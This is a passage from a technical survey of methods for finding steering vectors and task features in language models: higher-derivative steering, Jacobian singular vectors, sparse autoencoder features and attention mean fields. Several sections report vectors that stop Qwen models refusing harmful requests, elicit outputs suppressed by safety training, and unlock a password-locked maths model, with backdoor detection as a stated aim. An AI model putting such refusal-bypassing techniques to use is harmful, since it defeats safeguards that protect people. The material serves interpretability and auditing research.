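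The number of orthogonal directions also can't exceed the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 for the 7B model used in most of Mack's experiments. Mack considers this limit unnatural because theories of how networks compute suggest that they fit in many more directions than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap.

### How second derivatives separate them

With $\sigma(x)=x^2$, the parameters affect only the second-derivative term of the loss. The fit then approximates $T^{(2)}$ by a sum of arrays, each made from one output direction and two copies of one input direction.

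To see what this adds, suppose that both circuits in the 60-degree example respond non-linearly, with a second derivative of 1 at zero. Choose an output direction $w=\cos\varphi\,u_1+\sin\varphi\,u_2$ and consider only the change along $w$. Its second derivatives form the matrix

$$M(w)=\cos\varphi\;v_1v_1^{\top}+\sin\varphi\;v_2v_2^{\top}$$

The determinant of $M(w)$ is $0.75\cos\varphi\sin\varphi$, which is zero only when $w$ points along $\pm u_1$ or $\pm u_2$. At $u_1$ the matrix is $v_1v_1^{\top}$, which gives $v_1$, and at $u_2$ it gives $v_2$. For the blended output $p$ the determinant isn't zero, so a single circuit from $b$ to $p$ doesn't fit. The second derivatives therefore determine both true directions, apart from their signs.

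Finding such a decomposition is much harder in thousands of dimensions than in two. Computing the best fit is NP-hard in general, and ordinary gradient descent does badly even on easy artificial cases. Mack cites an algorithm by Ding and colleagues that provably recovers on the order of $d^{1.5}$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, or about 260,000 for $d=4{,}096$. But its running time grows as $d^{6.05}$, which is more than $10^{21}$ steps for the same $d$. Mack uses a method that needs much less computation, adapted from Sharan and Valiant, which alternately updates the outputs from the inputs and the inputs from the outputs. The original method is guaranteed to recover the directions if there are far fewer of them than dimensions and they don't overlap much. Mack's version exploits a symmetry of the second derivatives to save computation, but no longer has this guarantee.

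The 60-degree example shows why overlap matters. For a single input vector $v$, one round of updates gives

$$v\;\leftarrow\;\langle v_1,v\rangle^3\,v_1+\langle v_2,v\rangle^3\,v_2$$

followed by rescaling to length 1. If $v$ starts slightly closer to $v_1$ than to $v_2$, the cubes magnify the difference, but the overlap between $v_1$ and $v_2$ pulls the result back towards the middle. A short calculation shows that the two effects balance at exactly 60 degrees. If the true directions are further apart than that, a vector near the bisector moves away from it. If they are closer together, the vector drifts back. The second derivatives contain the answer in both cases, but this iteration only heads towards it in the first.

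### The exponential version

Mack recommends a third choice, $\sigma(x)=e^x-1$. All its derivatives at zero equal 1, so the same directions and strengths have to fit derivatives of every order at once. It also distinguishes a direction from its opposite, because its output grows quickly when $\theta$ points along $v_\ell$ but never falls below $-1$ when $\theta$ points the other way.

The infinite loss turns out to be convenient here. Multiplying out the squares and adding up the orders gives Taylor series with known sums. As long as $R$ is small enough for the series to converge, minimising the loss is the same as maximising

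$$\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,\big\langle u_\ell,\Delta(Rv_\ell)\big\rangle-\frac12\sum_{\ell,\ell'}\alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'}\langle u_\ell,u_{\ell'}\rangle\left(e^{\langle v_\ell,v_{\ell'}\rangle}-1\right)$$

The first part of the loss measures how far a vector of norm $R$ along $v_\ell$ moves the target layer in the direction $u_\ell$. The second part penalises pairs of terms that have similar inputs and similar outputs. The loss starts from derivatives at zero, but this form uses the actual change at norm $R$, which the experimenter can measure by running the model. The method is therefore not limited to describing the model's behaviour very close to its normal activations.

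With only one term, this objective reduces to the earlier one with $p=2$ and $q=1$, apart from the order of averaging. For a given $v$, the best unit vector $u$ points along $\Delta(Rv)$, which makes the first part $\alpha\|\Delta(Rv)\|$. Choosing the best $\alpha$ then leaves $\|\Delta(Rv)\|^2$ times a constant, so the best $v$ is the one that moves the target layer furthest. The earlier objective squares each token's change before summing, whereas $\Delta$ is already an average. If a vector moves the activations on one prompt by 3 and those on another by 3 in the opposite direction, the earlier objective gives 18 and the new one gives 0. Averaging therefore favours vectors with a consistent effect. Mack had not compared the two systematically, but expected averaging to generalise slightly better and to find less variety.

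The new algorithm, orthogonalised gradient iteration, trains all the vectors together instead of one after another. It starts from a rough version of the linear solution and repeats four steps:

1. Orthogonalise the input directions, so that they don't all converge on the same behaviour.
2. Add each vector $Rv_\ell$ to the model and compute the gradients of the first part of the objective. The gradient for $u_\ell$ is the observed change $\Delta(Rv_\ell)$. The gradient for $v_\ell$ is the adjustment that would push the target layer furthest along $u_\ell$.
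3. Replace every $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ with its gradient.
4. Normalise them all to length 1.

After about ten rounds, a least-squares calculation gives the strengths $\alpha_\ell$. Each round replaces a vector with its gradient instead of taking the usual small step. At a maximum on the sphere of unit vectors, the gradient points the same way as the vector, so the replacement leaves the vector's direction unchanged. The loop leaves out the similarity penalty and relies on orthogonalisation to keep the vectors apart. Because each round orthogonalises the vectors before updating them, they can still overlap at the end.

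How much this helps depends on the case. Suppose the two circuits in the 60-degree example respond exactly as $e^x-1$, with $R=1$, and the algorithm starts from the Jacobian's two singular vectors. The bisector never moves, because the two circuits affect it equally, so it remains a mixture of both. The other vector ends up about 12 degrees from one of the true directions, so the algorithm nearly finds that circuit.

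| Version | Derivatives it fits | When it is sure to recover the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | When they are orthogonal and differ in strength |
| Quadratic | Second | When they overlap little, though not with Mack's simplified algorithm |
| Exponential | All | No known guarantee |

All of these conditions also assume that the layers compute a sum of such terms, plus a small error. Mack calls the error the "truly deep" part of the computation and hopes that averaging over prompts and tokens keeps it small. The support for the exponential version is therefore mostly experimental. In one demonstration it recovered known directions in artificial data, but Mack describes this demonstration as very preliminary.

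Its big practical advantage is speed. It trains 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, using one prompt and a model with 7 billion parameters. Ten rounds for 512 vectors take 5,120 backward passes through the layers, slightly more than the 4,096 needed for the full Jacobian. The earlier search needed 100 to 1,000 steps per vector, so 512 vectors would have taken at least 51,200 steps.

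### Choosing the norm

Mack replaces trial and error with a rule for choosing $R$, based on the idea that interesting computation begins where the layers stop responding linearly. If $R$ is too small, the Jacobian dominates the loss and the mixing problem returns, while noisy high-order derivatives dominate if $R$ is too large.

The procedure draws some random unit vectors $r_j$, compares the change each one causes at norm $R$ with the change the Jacobian $J$ predicts, and adds up the squared errors:

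$$E(R)=\sum_j\left\|\Delta(Rr_j)-R\,Jr_j\right\|^2$$

It then solves $E(R)=\lambda$ for $R$. This means choosing $\lambda$ instead of $R$, but Mack suspected that a single $\lambda$ might work for many models, and used $\lambda=0.5$ for all the exponential networks. The same $R$ is then used for both training and steering.

The rule has already needed one correction. Mack applied the method to a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to produce gibberish in response to harmful requests. Calibration gave $R=0.21$, which was too weak to elicit anything meaningful, so Mack multiplied it by four for steering. The best vector then produced the kind of answer the training was meant to suppress in 62 per cent of cases, according to an automatic classifier. Someone who didn't know what kind of answer to expect might have concluded from the result at 0.21 that there was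 nothing to find.

### Which version generalises best

To compare the three versions, Mack trained them on harmful requests that Qwen1.5-7B-Chat normally refuses, and tested whether the vectors stopped the model from refusing other requests. Mack randomly shuffled the 521 requests ten times, each time training on the first 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 and keeping the last 100 for testing. Each version produced 512 vectors, with layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target.

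The exponential version did best at every number of training prompts, and its results seemed to peak at 12 prompts, although the uncertainty was large. The quadratic version beat the linear ones. Mack attributes this ranking to the ability to find non-orthogonal directions, which fits the theory. But the test doesn't isolate that ability, because the versions also differed in the number of distinct candidates. The linear and quadratic fits don't determine the sign of each direction, so Mack trained 256 directions for them and added their negatives, while the exponential version used 512 separately trained directions.

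Mack also tried a linear variant that saves compute by taking the Jacobian of only 32 random combinations of the target layer's coordinates. It did better than the exact Jacobian. Mack takes this as further evidence that requiring orthogonality is harmful, but the variant's input directions also come from a singular value decomposition, so they are orthogonal too. Some other property of the random combinations may explain the gain. Mack recommends trying this variant first when looking for one prominent behaviour, and the exponential version when looking for as many behaviours as possible.

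In every case, Mack used labels to choose the vector, ranking the candidates by how much they made the model prefer "Sure" to "Sorry" as the first word of its answer on the first 32 requests of each shuffle, and then tested only the top one. The 100 test requests were separate, so lucky selection didn't inflate the reported scores. But the scores measure how well the best vector produces a behaviour Mack chose in advance, not how many different behaviours the 512 vectors cover. In one of these runs, more than 200 vectors stopped the refusals, so they had much the same effect.

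The output directions did less well in a separate test. If $u_\ell$ represents refusal, ablating it at the target layer should stop the refusals, but ablating single output directions mostly failed to do this. Ablating an average of them gave a score of 2.55, where zero means no preference between "Sure" and "Sorry", compared with 7.30 for an average of the input directions. Mack suggests that the output directions may capture side effects of the decision to refuse. If so, they would be poor labels for what the circuits do, even if the input directions steer well.

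Some of the evidence for variety is anecdotal. Training with the same settings on a single request for bomb-making instructions produced vectors for games and role-play in Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has twice as many layers as the 7B model. One vector made the model treat the request as a question about music theory and explain that a "bomb" was a powerful chord progression. This vector resembles the Minecraft vector from the earlier search, and Mack had the impression that the linear variant, which needs less compute, missed vectors of this kind.

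### A mathematics model with a lock

The test on the password-locked DeepSeek-Math-7B comes closer to recovering a task. Greenblatt and colleagues had locked the model by training it to imitate the answers of a much weaker one, Pythia-1B. With the password, the locked model scored 65 per cent on a set of mathematics problems.

Mack trained 512 vectors on eight of the problems without the password, using the standard settings. Mack then chose the vector that did best on 32 validation problems and tested it on 100 others, where it raised the score from 3 to 23 per cent, about a third of the way to the unlocked score. The sampling error on 23 correct answers out of 100 is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gain. The objective contains no answers, so the vector can't have taught the model mathematics and must have used ability that the lock had suppressed.

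The fitting used only questions, but choosing one vector out of 512 required correct answers to 32 problems. Mack gives no figures for the other 511 vectors, so it is unclear how many of them would have revealed the lock to someone without the answers. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* calls the lack of supervision in the earlier search "a double-edged sword", because it can turn up behaviours that nobody thought to look for. The same is true here, but somebody has to sort through the results.

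A planted lock is also a favourable target because training had built a single switch that affected every mathematics problem. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary model's ability to give antonyms has no such switch. Mack also proposed backdoor detection as a use, but the tests with planted behaviours did not retry the wrong-addition backdoor, on which the earlier search had failed.

### A return to the Jacobian

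*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses the exponential version as a baseline and repeats the judgement that it works better than the linear and quadratic versions. The most direct follow-up instead examined how much can be done with the Jacobian alone.

*Power Steering*, a post from March 2026, uses the top singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers as steering vectors. It finds them by power iteration, which repeatedly applies $J^{\top}J$ to a set of trial vectors until they settle, so the full matrix never has to be computed. This takes about as much computation as 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, which makes it practical to cover every pair in a model. For Qwen3-8B, that took about half an hour on eight processors.

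Earlier results gave reason to expect this approach to fail. Mack's early linear test had failed, and a previous project that used Jacobians to look for features had disappointing results in language models. Mack pointed out that this project had studied neighbouring layers, but one of its members replied that using Jacobians from each layer to the last had made little difference.

*Power Steering* nevertheless repeated the arithmetic result from the earlier search. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, shown examples that give answers without any working, got about 6 per cent of similar problems right. A singular vector for layers 7 and 25 raised this to 90 per cent by making the model work in steps. It was the best vector from a search of 378 layer pairs, so some luck may have gone into the figure, but it also did well on related tasks:

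| Task | Without the vector (%) | With the vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like the training prompt | 7.5 | 80.0 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 0.0 | 71.2 |
| Problems with three variables | 6.2 | 85.0 |
| Chained operations | 11.2 | 83.8 |
| Easy word problems | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| Hard word problems | 79.0 | 68.0 |

The model could already multiply numbers directly with 97.5 per cent accuracy. The vector seems to help with problems written with variables, but it hurts performance on hard word problems, possibly because the norm was wrong for them. The same post also checked whether the direction occurs in normal use, as readers of Mack and Turner's first paper had requested. On arithmetic prompts, the unsteered activations had a component along this vector 3.68 times as large as along random directions, compared with 0.60 times on prompts without mathematics. This suggests that the model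 uses something close to this direction when it does arithmetic.

Ayyub and Strand made a broader comparison in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, testing Qwen3-14B on seven sets of questions about risky behaviour. The Jacobian vectors closely matched the earlier search when measured by the model's preference between possible first tokens, but the earlier search did modestly better on full written answers. Both steered more strongly than vectors computed from contrasting prompts.

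These results weaken the case for higher derivatives when the aim is to find one strong vector. They provide much less evidence about separating behaviours, where the 60-degree example gives reason to expect trouble. The singular vectors in *Power Steering* worked best on prompts where the model faced a clear choice, such as whether to refuse. On stories and code they mostly changed the style. After about the first five, the singular values were nearly equal, so the individual directions are poorly determined, as they are for two orthogonal circuits of equal strength. Some of these later vectors were still useful, including one that made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter in the role of a Victorian lighthouse keeper. When mapping the model, the post tested only one sign of each vector, so it may have missed behaviours that the opposite sign would produce. Neither the post nor Ayyub and Strand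 compared the Jacobian vectors with the exponential version, which was designed to handle both the 60-degree case and circuits of equal strength.

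## Sparse autoencoder features that detect or carry out a task

The methods so far search for directions that have a large effect when added to a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that instead learns a dictionary of directions that already recur in the activations as the model processes text, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. Training needs only plain text, so the dictionary may include directions for tasks that nobody thought to list, but researchers still have to find them among tens of thousands or even millions of entries.

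### Learning the dictionary

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the strength of feature $i$ is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i\big)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is therefore either off or on with some positive strength. The network then rebuilds the activation as

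$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction in the residual stream and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. Training minimises the average, over a large sample of text, of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its contribution, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, the network could spread each activation over a great many features. The penalty includes the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ because the network could otherwise avoid it by making the strengths small and the directions long.

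Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and these explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

The best-known sparse autoencoder features stand for topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but the training loss favors any direction that recurs often enough, whatever it represents. The residual stream contains information the model has computed to predict the next word, as well as a record of the text so far. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found features for an item's position in a list, whatever the item was. In the phrase "hot and cold", the state at "and" may already indicate that an antonym is coming. If enough text contains such pairs, a feature for that state lowers the loss.

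### Reducing a task vector to a few features

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for such entries in Gemma 1 2B, an open 18-layer model from Google. They trained dictionaries for every layer on 150 million tokens of web text. They also computed task vectors for 23 tasks, 20 from the datasets of Todd and colleagues and three that involve picking an item from a list. Each task vector was the average residual stream at the arrows in worked examples at layer 12, where the vectors worked well.

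Kharlapenko and colleagues fed each task vector to the autoencoder to see which features activated. On average, more than ten did, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector helped the model noticeably less than the original. They attribute this partly to averaging, since a task vector mixes the residual streams of many tokens, while the autoencoder was trained on one at a time. However, encoding each activation first and then averaging the features worked about as well, so the order of the steps is not the main problem.

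The objective is probably also part of the problem, because an autoencoder tries to reproduce the whole vector, including whatever else the prompts have in common, such as their layout. A component that is small but important for the task adds little to the squared error, so the reconstruction can lose it. The same applies to inference-time optimisation, which keeps the dictionary but searches directly for the best few features to rebuild a given vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried targets of 5 and 20 features and found that so few couldn't preserve the vector's effect.

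Steering vectors made from contrasting prompts cause similar problems. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which removing apparently irrelevant features from the reconstruction sometimes improved the steering. A sparse autoencoder can also only add features, not subtract them, which is a problem for vectors made by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's.

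Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore changed the objective. Their procedure, task vector cleaning, keeps the features that help the model do the task:

1. Encode the task vector to get a starting weight for each feature. Call the list of weights $\theta$.
2. Rebuild a vector from $\theta$ and add it at the arrow in prompts that contain a query but no examples.
3. Measure the loss on the correct answers, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta)$, which falls as the model gives those answers more probability.
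4. Adjust $\theta$ to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|_1$, and return to step 2.

Here $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the weight of a feature that doesn't lower the loss drifts towards zero. Cleaning uses 24 question-and-answer pairs, plus another 24 for evaluation, and takes about 40 seconds per task on Gemma 1 2B. It removed about 70 per cent of the active features while maintaining or sometimes improving the vector's effect. Across a range of models, including Gemma 2 and Phi-3, it removed 50 to 80 per cent.

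Because cleaning trains the vector to produce correct answers, it might build a good steering vector from features that the model never uses for the task. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that dictionaries with frozen random directions did about as well as trained ones at some kinds of causal editing, which makes this a real worry. Kharlapenko and colleagues compare cleaning with four alternatives, but none of them uses a random dictionary. The better evidence that the features are real comes from their behaviour on ordinary web text, which is not used in cleaning.

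### Carrying out a task and detecting it

On web text, many of the surviving features activate just before a word that completes the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues call them task-execution features. Feature 11618, for antonyms, activates on the "and" in phrases such as "light and darkness". Another feature activates just before English translations of foreign phrases.

A second kind, task-detection features, appears one layer earlier and is active on the word that completes the task. The antonym detector, feature 11050, responds to text such as a label that lists soluble and then insoluble fibre. The two kinds also separate clearly in prompts with worked examples. The table gives the share of their total activation that falls on each type of token, averaged over tasks:

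| Token in the prompt | Execution features (%) | Detection features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80 | 0.00 |
| Answer | 6.46 | 96.76 |
| Input word | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| End of line | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Opening instruction | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The features don't match the datasets one to one. Several translation tasks share a general English-to-foreign feature, so another feature must indicate the target language. A search that begins with datasets would treat English-to-French and English-to-Italian translation as two functions, even though they share a feature.

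Some execution features may also promote a category of words rather than carry out the whole task they are named after. The gerund feature is active before the second "-ing" word in phrases like "traveling and visiting". It could indicate only that a gerund comes next, while other parts of the model determine which verb it is. A feature for countries and cities could likewise promote place names in general. This explanation is less plausible for antonyms, which don't form a category of words because nearly any adjective is the antonym of something.

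### From "cold" to "slow"

Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to find which features lead to the answer in a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". They adapted a method by Marks and colleagues that uses gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the loss. They treated a feature at an arrow and the same feature at an answer as separate parts of the circuit. They measured the loss on every answer except the first, because circuits for copying dominated the results when they used only the last answer.

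For antonyms, the path runs as follows:

1. At "cold" and "small", the residual stream in layer 11 contains the detection feature, because each word completes a pair of opposites.
2. An attention layer moves this information from the answers to the last arrow. In the published example, a single attention feature carries it.
3. At the arrow, the execution feature becomes active in layer 12. Part of the signal passes through the perceptron.
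4. Later layers use the execution feature and the query "fast" to produce "slow".

The second step is consistent with Todd and colleagues' finding that the most important attention heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. The published path ends at the execution features, so it explains how the model detects that the task is to give an antonym, but not how it produces "slow".

To test the link between detection and execution, Kharlapenko and colleagues paired the strongest detector for each task with the strongest executor. They removed the detector's direction and held the attention patterns fixed, so the heads read from the same tokens as before, but without that direction. The activation of the matching executor fell substantially. Translation tasks also affected one another, as expected if they share features.

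Two tasks, giving a person's profession and turning a verb into a gerund, had unusually weak links. The links for professions may be weak because the dictionary has no single detector for that task. The strongest candidate responds to journalists. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that some detectors were split into several narrow features like this one, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their dictionaries.

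### Steering and ablation

The steering tests added one feature at a time at the arrow token in prompts without examples. The tests on Gemma 1 2B used the same strength for all features and tried every feature on every task. Most features with a strong effect helped only one task, but some helped several related tasks, such as translation tasks. Only a few features in each task vector helped much on their own. Detector features, added at the answer in a made-up example pair, were similarly specific to particular tasks.

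These results are better evidence that the features are specific than that they work well. The main chart rescales the scores for each task so that the best feature gets the top score, even if it barely helps. The scores also measure loss, which can fall a long way without the model getting the answer right. Suppose the right country has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a feature makes the model spread all its probability evenly over 200 countries. The loss falls from 9.2 to 5.3, more than 40 per cent, but the model would still be right only once in 200 tries.

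Subtracting features gave less specific results. When Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted each feature on prompts with 32 examples, features unrelated to a task often reduced accuracy on it substantially. The researchers concluded that steering alone may not be enough to study the mechanism.

They tested the full circuits using a score called faithfulness. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the complete model after they remove everything else, and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. Circuits of 500 features averaged 0.6 across tasks, and damaging performance on a task required removing several hundred features. When they removed features only from layers 11 and 12, keeping roughly 10 to 60 was enough to score 0.6. They then removed the most important features for one task until its faithfulness dropped to 0.3. Performance on other tasks mostly held, except for closely related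 tasks such as naming a person's language and naming a country's language.

The gradient estimates were poor in the early layers, so the search for circuits covered only layers 10 to 17 and missed any processing of the task before layer 10. Several features also seemed to compete for the same role, which makes it hard to identify one direction as Gemma 1 2B's antonym function.

### A second way to pick out task features

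Hoang and colleagues found task features in Gemma 2 2B without computing any task vectors. They gave the model 50,000 prompts for each of four tasks: copying the word that followed a random pattern, looking up a label for some trigger words, completing rules about invented words, and translating. They kept a feature if it was active just before the answer in at least 90 per cent of the prompts and consistently across different sets of examples. Then they removed all the selected features at once. As a control, they removed equally many other features with similar activation. Accuracy without removal is 100 per cent by construction, because they kept only prompts that the model answers correctly. They tested three dictionaries from a published collection, and one of them gave these results:

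| Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal (%) | Accuracy after removing controls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Label lookup | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

The model clearly needs these features, but they cannot all be specific to one task. The reported overlap implies that four of the five copying features were also among the nine label-lookup features. A feature that is active whenever the prompt contains a pattern to continue would pass the 90 per cent test on several tasks.

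Hoang and colleagues then removed each feature separately on many prompts and compared the resulting changes in the model's output scores. Across all three dictionaries, only 3 of the 239 selected features changed the output in a consistent direction, and another 3 stayed within a small set of directions. Of the rest, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 could not be classified. This is roughly what one would expect of a function, since a feature for copying has to raise the score of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. But noise would also look diffuse, so the drop in accuracy is stronger evidence that the features contribute to the tasks.

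### Where the labels come in

Both studies start from dictionaries trained without labels, then use labels to decide which features to examine. Kharlapenko and colleagues build prompts from correct examples of a known task, search for features with a cleaning step that minimises the loss on the correct answers, and rank features by how much they help each task. Hoang and colleagues rank features without using answers but still sort the prompts by task. Neither procedure would find a task that nobody had thought of, even if the dictionary contained a feature for it.

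Templeton and colleagues found a task feature without any list of tasks, while browsing features that become active on computer code. The feature, from the 1-million-feature dictionary, responded to functions that perform addition. It was active on the name "bar" when the code defined `bar` to add two numbers, but not when the code defined it to multiply them. It was also active when `bar` merely called another function that added, so it doesn't just respond to the plus sign.

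There are two pieces of evidence that the feature has an effect. First, it was among the ten features with the highest attribution when the model had to run code that used addition. Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much a feature contributes to the output. In other examples from the same work, these estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the effect of removing the feature. Second, the experimenters gave the model a prompt with a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model normally answered 2, but when they held the feature at five times its maximum natural strength, it answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum.

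The test is fair because addition and multiplication give different answers for the chosen numbers. But it uses a single prompt, with no success rate or comparison with other features, and the feature's strength is far outside its natural range. The model's explanation also fits two interpretations. The feature might make the model add, or it might indicate that the code defines an addition, which the model then carries out as usual. Templeton and colleagues compare the feature to a function vector, and one way to test that comparison would be to add the feature to prompts that contain numbers but no code.

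### Starting from the dictionary alone

Browsing found one such feature, but a systematic search would need a rule for ranking features without knowing the tasks. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) come closest to such a rule in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They decode a feature's direction into the 20 vocabulary tokens it most favours, then strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether those tokens become more likely. Computing this output score takes one run of the model per feature and requires no examples of any concept. Without filtering, steering produced about 0.5 to 0.6 of the favoured tokens per generated text. Keeping only features with an output score above 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4.

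This rule would probably discard the features that matter here. It gives high scores to features that promote the same tokens on every prompt, whereas an antonym feature should promote "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big". The prompt "In my experience," gives such a feature no word to take the antonym of. Arad and colleagues also found that high scores occur mainly in the last third of the model and that features in the middle layers score low. The task features in Gemma 1 2B lie near the boundary between the middle layers and the last third.

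A search for functions would have to vary the input. It could add each feature to short prompts containing different words and keep the features whose outputs change with the word. After this search, a person or another language model would look for a rule that connects each feature's inputs to its outputs and test it on new words. With 65,536 features, 20 words and five strengths, the search would take about 6.6 million short runs, which is practical for a small model. It needs several strengths because Kharlapenko and colleagues found no single strength that suited all the task features in Gemma 2 2B.

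Existing searches of this kind mostly look for reasoning behaviours. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder and treats each direction in its dictionary as a possible "reasoning vector". These directions are more like the vector that made Qwen work in steps than like an antonym function vector, because they change how the model approaches a problem.

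*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) searches with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a perceptron's output from its input. In its reasoning experiments, it samples 64 continuations for each step, groups them, and uses five transcoder features to steer towards one group. Over 2,445 comparisons, the correlation between steering strength and the change in the target group's score was 0.13. Steering strength therefore predicted very little of the change, though the paper takes the positive sign as support for the method.

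### Directions that ordinary text never activates

A dictionary can only contain directions that appear in the activations sampled from its training text, because an entry for any other direction would lower neither term of the loss. For example, a dictionary trained on web text probably wouldn't have a feature for Mack and Turner's planted cheese response. Searches that optimise a steering vector don't have this limitation, since they don't need the direction to appear in natural activations.

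Dictionaries can also miss rare directions. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens will get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion active features. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained on 150 million tokens, which would contain such a concept 0.15 times on average. Several broader features can together describe a concept that has no feature of its own, but a search that examines one feature at a time would miss it. Which features appear also depends on the dictionary's size and on the random seed.

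The usual reply is that most explanations are about ordinary use, and a direction that is never active in ordinary use can't explain what the model does there. This is a good reply for someone studying how a model produces antonyms, since web text is full of paired opposites, but it doesn't help an auditor looking for a hidden trigger. Training the dictionary on more specialised text would help with some rare tasks, but someone would first have to guess which text to use.

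## Attention heads that depart from their average behaviour

A sparse autoencoder finds directions that recur in ordinary text. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella instead use ordinary text to measure what each attention head does on average, then look for contexts in which the head departs from that average. A head that carries a task from the examples in a prompt has to behave differently when the examples change, so its departures from the average should contain information about the task. Measuring these departures doesn't require a list of tasks.

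### The average and the departure from it

An attention head gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. For each of these tokens, it also computes a vector, called a value, from the token's residual stream. The head's contribution is the weighted sum of the values.

Adler and colleagues sort tokens by type, so that every occurrence of "bank" belongs to the same type. When the present token has type $s$, the head's average contribution over a corpus is approximately

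$$\hat{\mathbf z}_s=\sum_t P_{st}\,v(\mathbf c_t)$$

This is the head's mean field. $P_{st}$ is the average attention the head gives to type $t$ when the current token has type $s$. $\mathbf c_t$ is the average residual stream of type $t$ at that layer, and $v(\mathbf c_t)$ is the value the head computes from it. The averages come from up to 2 million tokens of web text. The 1,000 most frequent types, which cover about two-thirds of the text, have separate entries. After removing what all types have in common, the predicted contributions of a layer's heads had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.87 with the measured ones across five models.

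To predict what the head will do in one context $X$, they keep only the types that occur in it:

$$\hat{\mathbf z}_X=\sum_{t\in X}\hat A_t\,\boldsymbol\mu_t,\qquad \hat A_t=\frac{n_t W_{st}}{\sum_{t'\in X} n_{t'}W_{st'}}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of times type $t$ occurs in the context, $W_{st}$ is the average attention that each occurrence receives, and $\boldsymbol\mu_t$ is the average value of type $t$. Dividing by the sum makes the predicted weights add up to 1. The prediction ignores word order. If $\mathbf z_X$ is the head's actual contribution, the deviation is

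$$D=1-\cos(\mathbf z_X,\hat{\mathbf z}_X)$$

It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the context is "river bank", the present token is "bank", and values have two coordinates. On average, "bank" gives 0.1 of its attention to an occurrence of "river" and 0.3 to itself. Since no other words are present, these are rescaled to sum to 1, which gives predicted weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If the average values are $(4,0)$ for "river" and $(0,4)$ for "bank", the predicted contribution is $(1,3)$.

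Now suppose the head gives half its attention to each word. The value of "bank" is $(2,4)$ here, because earlier layers have recorded that this bank is beside a river. The actual contribution is $0.5\,(4,0)+0.5\,(2,4)=(3,2)$. Its cosine similarity with the prediction is 0.79, so the deviation is 0.21.

### Unusual attention and unusual content

The example contains both possible sources of deviation. If $A_t$ is the actual attention to type $t$ and $\bar{\mathbf v}_t$ is its actual value in the context, then

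$$\mathbf z_X-\hat{\mathbf z}_X=\sum_t (A_t-\hat A_t)\,\bar{\mathbf v}_t+\sum_t \hat A_t\,(\bar{\mathbf v}_t-\boldsymbol\mu_t)$$

The first sum is zero if the head attends as predicted, and the second is zero if the attended tokens have their average values. For "river bank", the sums are $(0.5,-1)$ and $(1.5,0)$. Adler and colleagues divide the deviation according to how much each sum turns the contribution away from the predicted direction. In this example, unusual attention accounts for 0.075 of the deviation and unusual content for 0.135.

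They measured both parts on four kinds of prompt, averaging over all heads:

| Prompt | GPT-2, attention | GPT-2, content | Gemma-2-2B, attention | Gemma-2-2B, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, partly repeated | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Five worked examples of a task | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Web text | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
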